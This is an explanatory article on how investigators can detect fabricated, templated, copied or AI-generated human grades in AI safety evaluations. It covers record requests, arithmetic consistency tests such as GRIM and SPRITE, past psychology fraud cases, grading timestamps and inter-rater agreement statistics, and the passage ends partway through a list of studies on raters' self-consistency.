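# Detecting fabricated or templated human grading in AI safety evaluations

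## Human grades in AI safety evaluations and how they can be false

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does dangerous things or could help a person do them. Software can score some of these tests, such as those with multiple-choice questions. It cannot as easily judge whether a chatbot replied well to someone in despair, or whether a plan for making a virus would work, so developers and researchers ask people to read and grade the model's outputs. They then summarize the grades as a percentage or an average to support a claim such as "the new model gives fewer harmful answers than the old one".

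A claim based on human grades is sound only if the people named in the records did the grading. If the claim relies on agreement between graders, each must also have graded without knowing the others' grades. Readers mostly take both conditions on trust. Investigators can check them by examining the records, the grade statistics and the wording of the comments, and by regrading a sample.

### From a model's output to a published figure

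Suppose researchers want to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and collect 200 of its responses to dangerous or borderline requests. Each response is an item, meaning one thing to be graded. A rater is a person whom the records name as having graded items. Here, two raters, A and B, label every item harmful or not harmful, score its severity from 1 to 5, and write down a reason, called the rationale.

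Before grading starts, the researchers write a rubric, the rules raters use to choose a grade. A coordinator then assigns the items to raters. In item 57 of an invented set, a user asks for a message that will frighten a former partner. The chatbot declines to write a threat but offers a "firm" draft that mentions the partner's new address. Rater A labels the response harmful, severity 4, and gives the rationale "mentions the address, reads as a threat". Rater B labels it not harmful, severity 2, and writes "declines the threat".

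A and B disagree, so the item goes to adjudication, in which the raters discuss the disagreement or another rater settles it. Here a third rater sides with A. If that rater is a careful expert, the researchers may also use the result as a reference label, the grade they treat as correct for the item. They then combine item 57 with the other items in a summary table. A and B have produced 400 labels, 400 severity scores and 400 rationales, but the published paper may contain only one harmfulness rate, one mean severity and one agreement figure, the share of items on which the two gave the same grade. Changing a single final label moves the harmfulness rate by half a percentage point, and readers could not detect the change from the table.

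The agreement figure also relies on the assumption that neither rater knew the other's grades before giving their own. Matching labels are some evidence that the rubric works if the raters reached them separately, but hardly any if one rater already knew the other's answer.

### What rests on these grades

Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). For many claims, the eval (evaluation) is essentially what a small number of people wrote in a form.

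Rates of harmful or undesirable answers are the clearest example of safety results that can depend on human grades. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. By their grades, a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI also had evidence from automated tests and live traffic, but these three figures depend on the clinicians' grades. OpenAI reported that its experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. It did not state in the announcement how many clinicians graded each response.

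Tests of dangerous capabilities often depend on fewer people. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic had over a dozen experts probe whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that a model has reached CB-1, the first of its two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. The median was 2, with two biology experts giving a 3 and nobody giving a 4. On a panel of that size, a few false scores might have moved the median below 2. In a separate trial, "multiple external expert graders" independently assessed plans that ten biologists had drafted with the model's help. In its account of that trial, Anthropic gives no figure for how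 closely the graders agreed.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that Anthropic had an outside firm, Deloitte, grade plans against a detailed rubric in an earlier trial on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon. An outside grader presumably has less reason to please the developer, but hiring one does not make the grades public. Sometimes there is hardly any grading. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that the model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers.

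Evaluators also use human grades to decide whether to trust an LLM grader, a large language model used to grade items, usually because people are too slow or too expensive. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual check in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate each item in a test set, the evaluators merge those ratings into one "gold label" per item, and the LLM grader passes if it agrees with the gold labels at a high rate. It may then score thousands of items that no person reads, so false gold labels can affect grades far beyond the test set.

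*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM grader to score how well commercial models resist misuse in chemistry and biology, and how usable their harmful answers are. Three human experts agreed closely with each other, but the LLM grader scored 23.8 points higher than they did on the first measure and 18.4 points higher on the second, on a 100-point scale. The researchers concluded that the grader could rank models but could not measure absolute risk. If someone had fabricated the expert grades by lightly editing the LLM grader's scores, they would have hidden the gap, and the grader would have seemed able to measure absolute risk too.

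Human grades are more fragile when each item has few raters. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, put the usual number at one to five and argue that reliable results often need more than ten. They are concerned that so few raters cannot capture honest disagreement. Having few raters also gives a dishonest rater more influence, since one rater out of two supplies half the data.

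### Six ways a grade can be false

The failures below differ in what happened and in who is to blame. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Failure | Who commits it | How it could happen with raters A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades invented by the researcher | Whoever compiles the results | B never received the items, and the researcher types 200 labels into B's column |
| Grades invented by the rater | The rater | B clicks through the 200 items without reading the responses |
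| Templated grades | Usually the rater, sometimes a researcher filling gaps | B gives every response that opens with an apology a 1 and pastes in the same rationale |
| Grades copied from another rater | The rater who copies, perhaps with help from whoever shared the file | B opens A's sheet, enters A's labels and alters a few |
| LLM grades passed off as human | The rater, or a researcher who presents a model's output as an expert's | B pastes each response into a chatbot and enters its verdict |
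| Agreed grades recorded as independent | Usually the researcher or coordinator | A and B settle their differences on a call and overwrite their first labels, and the paper presents the result as independent grading |

Strictly defined, a fabricated grade is a recorded grade that no rater reached by judging the item. This definition covers invented grades, whoever invents them, and LLM verdicts that a rater enters without reading the item. The other failures fit it less neatly.

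A templated grade is a score pattern or rationale that someone reuses across items with little or no regard to the item. If B pasted one sentence under all 200 responses, the text alone doesn't show whether B judged them. B might have judged every response and pasted the sentence to avoid typing, in which case the scores are real and only the rationales are worthless. Or B might have given the responses no thought beyond that sentence.

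When one rater copies another's grades, a single real judgement is counted twice. The second rater repeats the first rater's mistakes as well as the correct grades, which produces shared errors, meaning items on which both raters give the same grade but the reference label differs. Discussion between raters can also produce shared errors, but in that case both raters did consider the item, and only the claim that they graded independently is false. Raters who were told to confer may not know that someone later described their grades as independent, so it would be wrong to accuse them of misconduct.

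The line between human and LLM grading is probably the hardest to draw. Some contractors have lost rating work for using AI, which is a clear enough breach of their rules. But many firms now have a person check a grade that an AI has drafted, and call the result "human-reviewed". Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* cites a controlled study in which crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggested labels worked no faster, but felt more confident and moved towards the suggestions. The same AI then scored better against the labels it had influenced. A grader who reads an item and the AI's draft verdict, then clicks "approve", has judged something, but not independently of the AI. A paper that describes such grades simply as human is misleading, even if the graders sincerely agreed with every verdict they approved.

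Real grades can also be matched to the wrong responses. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers by AI research agents, distinguishes fabrication, where nobody produced the reported number, from misattribution, where the number is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. A coordinator who pastes last month's grades beside this month's responses misattributes them without lying, but the published rate is just as wrong as if the grades had been fabricated.

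### Careless grading is something else

Many poor grades are real judgements made by people. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that people who rate AI outputs for a living complain of vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training and too little time per task. A person who spends twenty seconds on item 57 at the end of a long shift may well miss the address. The resulting grade is bad evidence, but it is still that person's judgement of the item.

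Even attentive raters vary. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between real differences in how people read the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one answer when they find two reasonable. For example, B might find "harmful" and "not harmful" equally defensible for item 57 but have to pick one.

Grading is careless rather than false if the rater still looked at the item and let it decide the grade. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes a clear case of false grading. An anonymous contractor who worked on training models for several firms admitted to ignoring the outputs and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst one. A rater who reads only the first sentence of each response falls somewhere between careless and false, and a spreadsheet of grades won't show exactly where.

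Careless grading can be addressed with a clearer rubric, more time or more raters, whereas invented grades should be thrown out and may justify an accusation. Yet both can leave similar traces, such as very short working times or thin rationales, so a statistical or textual warning of this kind is a reason to look more closely but proves nothing on its own.

### What published papers leave out

Outsiders who want to examine human grading more closely often find little information about it. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. It surveyed how researchers report human evaluation of long, free-form text written by AI, starting with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to study long-form text and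 use human evaluation. The team sampled 356 of those from 2024 and 2025, and human readers confirmed that 284 qualified. Five annotators then coded the 284 by hand, checking among other things for 20 details needed to reproduce the evaluation.

| Detail | Share of the 284 papers that omit it |
|---|---|
| Number of items graded | 15% |
| Number of raters | 23% |
| Instructions given to raters | 48% |
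| A figure for agreement between raters | 54% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 70% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 83% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, and none reported them all. If anything, these figures overstate how much papers report, because the annotators gave credit for any information at all. Some omissions are reasonable. A study with one rater has no agreement to report, and one that settles every disagreement by discussion may not need to report it. But only 51% of the papers that mention more than one rater give an agreement figure.

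How far this applies to safety work is less certain, because only 26 of the 284 papers fell under "safety and jailbreaking" (jailbreaking means tricking a model past its safeguards), and that category also includes topics like hallucination and privacy. The survey did not cover company system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) do cover them, and criticize such reports for often omitting basic details of method. They propose a reporting standard under which developers would describe who the human graders were, how they graded and how far they agreed.

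None of these gaps is a sign of fabrication. Mei and colleagues report their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another. Most likely, an earlier figure was left in the later passage, since they say everyone had also reached 73% during training. Careful researchers often make mistakes like this. The invented study of 200 items and two raters would not stand out in Mei and colleagues' survey. The median sample there was 170 items, and a fifth of the papers that gave a number of raters had two. If the invented study left out the details that papers usually omit, a reader could not tell whether rater B existed.

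### The lack of a confirmed case

A modest search of news reports and research papers found no confirmed public case of invented human grades in an AI safety evaluation. The closest case is the contractor who chose at random, but that was training work, and the account comes from one anonymous person.

A clean public record offers little reassurance, because most safety testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes, and outsiders cannot expose grades they never see. Companies in other industries have hidden serious problems from the public. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. These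 cases do not show that AI developers do anything similar.

The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that invented grades are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 500 evaluations with human grades, that 1 in 100 contains invented grades, and that 1 in 50 of those becomes public. The chance of no public case is then about 90%. If invented grades were ten times as common, at 1 in 10 evaluations, the chance would still be about 37%. The absence of public cases therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about two and a half, which is far too little to settle whether the grades in any particular evaluation are real.

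## Obtaining the records and checking the reported numbers

Raters who grade 200 responses leave records in a grading tool, a shared spreadsheet, email and payroll. An investigator should begin by asking for these records, because someone who fabricated the grades would have to fabricate these too in order to provide them. If the researchers refuse or have lost the records, the investigator can still do some arithmetic checks on the published figures.

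### What to request

The right-hand column refers to the invented study with raters A and B.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every rater's grade for every item, before adjudication | Whether B graded all 200 responses, and where A and B first disagreed |
| Rationales | Whether the reasons fit the responses, and whether a rater reused text |
| Timestamps for opening and saving each item | How fast B worked, and whether B began only after A had finished |
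| Edit history | Who changed a label, when, and whether they had seen A's labels by then |
| Dated versions of the rubric | Whether A and B followed the same rules, and whether a rationale cites a rule that did not exist yet |
| Assignment logs | Whether the coordinator ever sent B item 57, and whether B could open A's sheet |
| Payment logs | Whether anyone paid B, and for how many items or hours |

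If the researchers can supply only one of these, it should be the table of grades before adjudication, since the settled labels always match once disagreements have been resolved. The table also allows very simple checks. Data Colada, a blog on research methods to which Simonsohn contributes, describes a psychology paper that was retracted after a reader looked at the posted data. The paper described a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, but the file contained decimals and negative numbers.

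A spreadsheet of scores is fairly weak evidence on its own, since someone who made up the reported mean could also make up the scores behind it. It is stronger evidence when it matches records that other people keep, such as the grading platform's logs or the finance department's payment records. Gaps in those records can have innocent explanations. A grader may be a salaried colleague who wasn't paid separately, and a small team may have assigned the items in conversation without leaving a record.

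Many requests for data fail. Uri Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, recalls asking researchers for data, sometimes out of suspicion and sometimes out of curiosity. The most common reply was that the data no longer existed, for reasons such as dead hard disks, stolen laptops and corrupted files. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, requested the data behind 21 psychology articles with suspicious averages and got usable data or details for nine. Eight of the nine came in response to a first e-mail that said only that they wanted to verify the article's claims, so it seems sensible to start with a neutral request. Missing data is too common to be strong evidence of misconduct, but it leaves the claim unsupported.

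### Whether a reported mean is possible

When only a paper is available, a reader can check whether its numbers are consistent. Some checks are simple arithmetic, such as whether the percentages in a table add up to 100. The best-known formal check is Brown and Heathers's GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), which checks whether a reported mean of whole-number scores is possible given the number of scores. The scores must add up to a whole number, so only certain means can occur.

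Suppose the invented study reports a mean severity of 3.48 for 20 responses about stalking, each scored once as a whole number from 1 to 5. The scores must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. To allow for rounding, the reader can multiply both ends of the range that rounds to 3.48, from 3.475 up to but not including 3.485, by 20. The total would have to be at least 69.5 and less than 69.7, and no whole number is in that range. The mean, the number of scores or the description of the scale must be wrong.

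The test weakens as the number of scores grows. With 20 scores, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean typed at random has an 80% chance of failing. With 75 scores, that chance falls to 25%, but at least one of six such means would still fail about 82% of the time. With 100 or more scores, practically every mean reported to two decimals passes. The test therefore cannot check the mean severity of all 200 responses unless the researchers report a third decimal, but it can still check means for smaller groups of responses.

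### Whether a reported agreement is possible

The same reasoning applies to percentages, including the share of items on which two raters agree. If A and B both graded 30 items, they cannot have agreed on 95% of them, because that would be 28.5 items. Agreement on 28 items is 93%, and agreement on 29 is 97%.

Percentages given to one decimal place are more useful because, as Brown and Heathers point out, they can be tested for samples of up to 1,000. In the full invented study of 200 items, each item is worth half a percentage point, so agreement could be 87.5% but not 87.3%. A figure rounded to 87% would always pass the check, because every whole percentage is possible with 200 items.

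Missing grades are one innocent explanation. If B skipped some of the 30 items and the coordinator calculated agreement only on the items both raters graded, 95% is possible with 19 to 22 items. The reader needs to know how many items were used, but most papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues don't report this. A figure averaged over several pairs of raters also rests on more comparisons than there are items. Three raters grading 30 items make 90 comparisons, although 95% is impossible with 90 as well.

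### How an honest number can fail

Fractional scores cause some of the worst mistakes. A mean of 3.48 is impossible for 20 whole-number scores, but if it is the average of both raters' scores for the 20 responses, it rests on 40 scores, and a total of 139 gives 3.475, which rounds to 3.48. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a dispute of this kind over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic applied GRIM as if each participant had given one whole-number rating. The experimenters replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, and with the right denominator some of the seemingly impossible means became possible. Brown and Heathers similarly misread one of their own nine cases.

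Rounding also affects whether a reported mean is possible. A mean printed as 3.4 for 16 scores is possible if the researchers rounded to one decimal, but impossible if they meant 3.40 and their software dropped the zero. Values exactly halfway between two decimals are harder to check because some programs round them up and others round to the nearest even digit. Brown and Heathers accept either result. The 2026 preprint counts a mean as a "borderline" failure if it would be possible only with the halfway value rounded down. The stricter rule could lead to an allegation based only on a software setting, so the lenient one seems better when investigating a named person.

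Even genuine failures are common in honest work. Brown and Heathers screened 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean or percentage. They obtained nine sets of data or details, which all confirmed some reporting problem, but the causes were mostly mundane, such as a misreported sample size, missing answers, or the wrong cells selected in an Excel formula. If about half of honest papers fail somewhere, one failure can at most double the odds of fabrication, even if every fabricated paper fails. Many fabricated papers won't fail, because someone who types 200 invented scores into a spreadsheet and lets the software calculate the mean will always pass.

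When a reported mean is impossible, checking the test statistic can help show whether someone simply mistyped the mean. Researchers usually compare two means with a test statistic, which software calculates from the original scores. If someone merely mistyped a mean, the printed statistic should not match the printed means. If it matches them exactly, Brown and Heathers suspect that somebody may have calculated the statistic from those means, without any underlying data.

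### Reconstructing the scores

A standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean, narrows the possibilities further. SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) finds sets of scores that would produce a reported mean and standard deviation. It starts with any set of scores that has the right total, then repeatedly raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, which keeps the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches.

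Suppose 20 severity scores have a mean of 3.45 and a standard deviation of 1.19. Counting by hand (the usual formula divides by 19, one less than the number of scores) gives exactly 13 possible distributions. Three of them are:

| Responses scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

The 13 possible sets of scores look very different, and we can't tell from the summary figures which one is real. But every set contains at least one 5, and between 7 and 15 scores of 4 or 5. If the researchers also report that no response reached the top of the scale, or that only a quarter scored 4 or more, at least one of their reported results is wrong.

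Reconstruction can also expose a strange pattern behind ordinary-looking numbers. RDocumentation's *unsum* gives an example with 130 scores from 1 to 5, a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Although the mean is near the middle of the scale, on average about 88% of the scores in the possible samples are 1s or 5s. Raters might split like that on whether a chatbot refused, but it would be odd for a graded judgement of severity.

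SPRITE finds only some of the possible samples, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. A newer method called CLOSURE lists them all but needs much more computing. Both require the scale, the number of scores and the formula used for the standard deviation. For example, 20 whole-number scores with a mean of 3.45 can have a standard deviation of 1.20 if the researchers divided by 20 when calculating it, but not if they divided by 19.

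### Numbers that are too similar

Reported figures can each be possible and still be too similar to one another. Simonsohn noticed this in the work of two social psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, at first using only published means and standard deviations.

Sanna and colleagues published a paper in 2011 on whether being physically higher up makes people kinder. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed level, then poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The group means differed widely, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams. With groups this small, chance alone should usually make the standard deviations differ by several grams.

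To measure how unlikely this was, Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing three random groups from normal distributions with the reported means and one shared standard deviation. Assuming a shared standard deviation favoured Sanna, because any true difference between the groups would make such similar results less likely. Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had standard deviations as similar to each other as the published ones. Simonsohn thought this too weak for so serious a suspicion, so he combined the paper's three experiments, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers matched. He had picked the test because the numbers looked odd, which makes a small probability weaker evidence. He therefore also checked similar studies by other researchers, where the standard deviations varied far more, and other papers by Sanna, where they were again too similar.

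In Smeesters's case, the means were too similar. He and a colleague had given 169 people a general knowledge quiz under 12 conditions, and predicted high scores in six and low scores in the other six. The high means ranged from 11.43 to 12.07 and the low ones from 9.07 to 9.78. With about 14 people per condition, chance should typically move each mean about 0.75 of a point from its true value. The means in each set of six should therefore have varied by about that much even if their true values were identical, but they varied by only about a third as much. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means as similar as these.

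Simonsohn then obtained the raw data for both papers, ruled out typing errors, and reran the simulations using the actual scores instead of scores drawn from bell curves. The results barely changed. The raw data also contained anomalies that were not visible in the summary statistics. Smeesters's quiz scores were spread too evenly within each condition, as if someone had avoided repeating a number too often. In another of his studies, people said what they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. Those willing to pay more for one tended to offer less for the other, with a correlation of -0.67. When Simonsohn asked the same questions himself, the correlation was +0.80.

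Smeesters resigned in June 2012. According to Erasmus Magazine's *RSM professor resigns after fraud*, he told his university's committee that a hard drive crash had destroyed his data and that he had lost the paper originals when he moved. The committee did not believe him. He admitted selecting data to make results statistically significant, but did not feel guilty because he thought many in his field did the same. Erasmus Magazine's *More culpable errors discovered in articles by Smeesters* (2014) reports that a second inquiry examined 22 publications and faulted four more articles. In at least one case, his co-authors could not have vouched for the data because they had no part in collecting it, according to the retraction notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Retraction appears for paper by social psychologist Dirk Smeesters* (2012).

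Less is publicly known about Sanna. According to the *Nature* article quoted in The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2012), he left the University of Michigan in 2012 and asked a journal to retract three papers, but his former university did not release its review and Michigan did not explain his departure. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* shows that the retractions continued. Simonsohn's 2012 draft calls both cases fraud, but the abstract of the journal version, *Just Post It*, uses "suspected fraud", which is safer wording, at least for Sanna.

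This kind of simulation needs adjusting for AI evaluations. Simonsohn compared separate groups of people, while evaluators often give two models the same requests and have the same raters grade both. The two means may then be close because the requests and raters are the same. A fair simulation has to keep those pairings, which normally requires the item-by-item grades.

### Timestamps and grading speed

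Timestamps are a more direct way to check whether a rater could have read the items. Suppose each response in the invented study is about 600 words long. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, one response takes 144 seconds to read, before any time to think or write a rationale. If B's median time per item is 21 seconds, B had time to read fewer than 90 words of a typical response. Reading all 200 responses would take eight hours, but at the median pace B would finish them in 70 minutes. The median is better than the mean here because a single item left open over a lunch break can raise the mean enough to hide many hurried grades.

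The investigator should first find out what the timestamps record. Some tools record when a rater opens and saves each item, and others record only the save. If B read the responses offline, made notes and typed in the grades afterwards, the 21 seconds is only the time spent typing. If a coordinator uploaded B's spreadsheet in one batch, all 200 grades may carry nearly the same time. B might also have opened ten responses in separate tabs and read them before saving any. Any of these ways of working should have left something to check, such as the original spreadsheet, an upload entry or B's notes.

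Some fast grades are legitimate even when the timestamps are accurate. A one-line refusal takes only a few seconds to grade, so the investigator should compare each time with the length of the response. A rubric may also let raters label a response harmful as soon as they reach the first dangerous instruction. Fast "not harmful" labels on long responses are stronger evidence of skipped reading, because B can hardly rule out a threat in the last paragraph without reaching it. If B spent about 20 seconds on short and long responses alike, and no offline work or batch upload explains it, B probably did not read most of the long ones. The timestamps would still not show whether B guessed, copied A's labels or pasted the responses into a chatbot.

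## Measuring agreement and estimating how much to expect

The labels can sometimes show whether B copied from A. An investigator who has the grades from before adjudication can measure how closely A and B agreed, then judge whether two people working separately would have agreed that closely. Measuring agreement is simple, but judging whether it is too high is harder because almost everyone who uses agreement statistics is worried about too little agreement.

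### Allowing for chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same grade. Suppose A and B labelled the 200 responses in the invented study like this:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| A: not harmful | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

Raters A and B agreed on 190 of 200 items, or 95%. But much of that agreement would have occurred even if B had assigned 42 "harmful" labels at random without reading any responses. Most of B's "not harmful" labels would still have matched A's, because both raters use that label most of the time.

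Cohen's kappa, the best-known chance-corrected measure, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A labelled 22% of the responses harmful and B labelled 21% harmful. If their labels were unrelated, both would label a response "harmful" on 0.22 × 0.21 = 0.046 of the items and "not harmful" on 0.78 × 0.79 = 0.616. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.662. Observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.85. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

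*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure, which matters even more when someone's honesty is in question. With 200 items, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.94 for A and B, so little can be concluded from the difference between their 0.85 and another pair's 0.80.

### When one label is rare

Kappa can be very low even when raters agree on nearly everything. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example of 100 posts, one of which is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other labels all 100 as not hateful. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 99%.

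Something similar could easily happen in a safety evaluation, since a well-behaved model produces few harmful responses. Suppose A and B had both rated 2 responses harmful and 188 not harmful, and each had rated another 5 harmful that the other had not. Agreement is still 95%, but expected agreement is now 93%, and kappa falls to 0.26. The raters agree on only 2 of the 12 responses that at least one of them rated harmful.

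High percentage agreement is therefore unsurprising when one label is rare. A low kappa doesn't rule out copying, because B could have produced the same table by copying A's sheet and changing ten labels, five in each direction.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to rare labels. With two labels, its estimate is twice the product of the average share of items the raters call harmful and the average share they call not harmful. In the rare-harm example, this is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.068, which gives an AC1 of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the original table. Kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.26 when harmful responses became rare.

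The same split occurs in real data. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored model outputs from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, averaged 0.16, while AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores, averaged 0.76. The annotators mostly gave similar scores, with 73% of pairs no more than one point apart, but alpha was low because scores varied little from one output to another. An investigator should ask for the table of counts as well as the statistic, since either alpha or AC2 could be misleading on its own.

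### Which statistic suits which grades

Cohen's kappa suits the harmfulness labels in the invented study because the same two raters labelled every item and the labels have no order. Designs without these features need a different measure.

| Statistic | Grades it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any labels, two raters at a time | Makes no allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels from the same two raters throughout | Can be very low when one label is rare |
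| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores from the same two raters throughout | Depends on the penalty chosen for large gaps |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels from three or more raters, who may change from item to item | Needs the same number of ratings for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores from any number of raters, even with some missing | Can be very low when scores barely vary |
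| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels, especially with a rare category | Can stay high when raters disagree about the rare category |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Has several versions that give different results |

Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones, which makes sense for the severity scores, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts a quarter as much as a four-point gap with linear weights, and a sixteenth as much with quadratic weights.

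Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's share is one third. The researcher averages these shares over all items and corrects for chance as before, using the pooled labels from all raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. When two raters each label every item, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa. For A and B it is also 0.85.

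The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than from raters or random error. Some versions measure whether raters give the same scores, and others measure only whether their scores rise and fall together. If rater B always scored severity one point below rater A, the second type of ICC would still be 1. The ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports both for three psychiatrists who graded chatbot responses about mental health. Over all their ratings, the ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of the three. Reporting only the panel figure can make individual raters look much more consistent than they are.

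Investigators will often have to calculate these figures themselves. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the proportion in the wider literature may be lower.

### Why the usual thresholds do not help

Researchers mostly calculate agreement to find out whether their rubric is too vague or their raters need more training, so the conventional thresholds are minimums. On a widely used scale, a kappa above 0.61 is "substantial". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring, and at least 0.80 where the scores decide whether a company may deploy a system.

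A and B would pass all of these tests. They would also pass if B had copied all of A's labels, which would give a perfect kappa of 1. None of these scales sets a level above which agreement becomes suspicious, and it is hard to see how a general one could exist. Two people deciding whether a chatbot refused a request might honestly agree almost every time, while two people scoring its empathy probably would not.

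The investigator therefore has to estimate a plausible upper range of agreement for the task. They can check how consistently each rater repeats their own grades, look at how closely raters have agreed on similar tasks, or calculate how accurate A and B would have to be. Each method has weaknesses, so it makes sense to use as many as the records allow.

### Raters' agreement with themselves

People who grade the same item twice don't always give it the same grade. This inconsistency limits how closely two graders can agree, because their passing moods and slips match only by chance.

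Classical test theory, the traditional statistical account of measurement error, makes the limit precise. It treats each grade as the rater's stable view of the item plus a temporary error. If A and B grade independently, their errors are unrelated, so only their stable views can make their grades correlate. Even if those views are identical, the errors dilute the correlation. The result is:

correlation between A and B ≤ √(A's correlation with A's own repeated grades × B's correlation with B's own)

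Suppose that in the invented study, A's repeated labels correlate at 0.80 with A's original labels, and B's repeated labels correlate at 0.75 with B's original labels. The ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77. If we count "harmful" as 1 and "not harmful" as 0, the two raters' original labels correlate at 0.85, which is above the ceiling. Taken at face value, this means A and B were making the same temporary errors, which independent raters should not do.

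But the ceiling is only an estimate. If each rater repeated 50 items, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, so an agreement of 0.85 would prove nothing. Even if both raters regraded all 200 items, the margin of error would still be roughly 0.08 either way. The estimate also depends on when the raters repeat the task. If they repeat it the same afternoon, they may remember their first grades, which makes the ceiling too high. If they repeat it a year later, their standards may have changed, which makes the ceiling too low and could lead an investigator to accuse two honest people of agreeing too well.

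Studies of self-agreement vary as much as one would expect from this:

- In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic text and were on average 86 to 91% consistent with themselves, depending on the labels they used. These percentages make no allowance for chance.
- Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students grade chatbot responses one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same responses in pairs. The students' two sets of judgements matched with a weighted kappa of only 0.50 to 0.54. The change of format probably explains part of this.
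- Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, three times over, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert had designed the labels, yet kappa between the expert's own runs was only 0.17 to 0.29.

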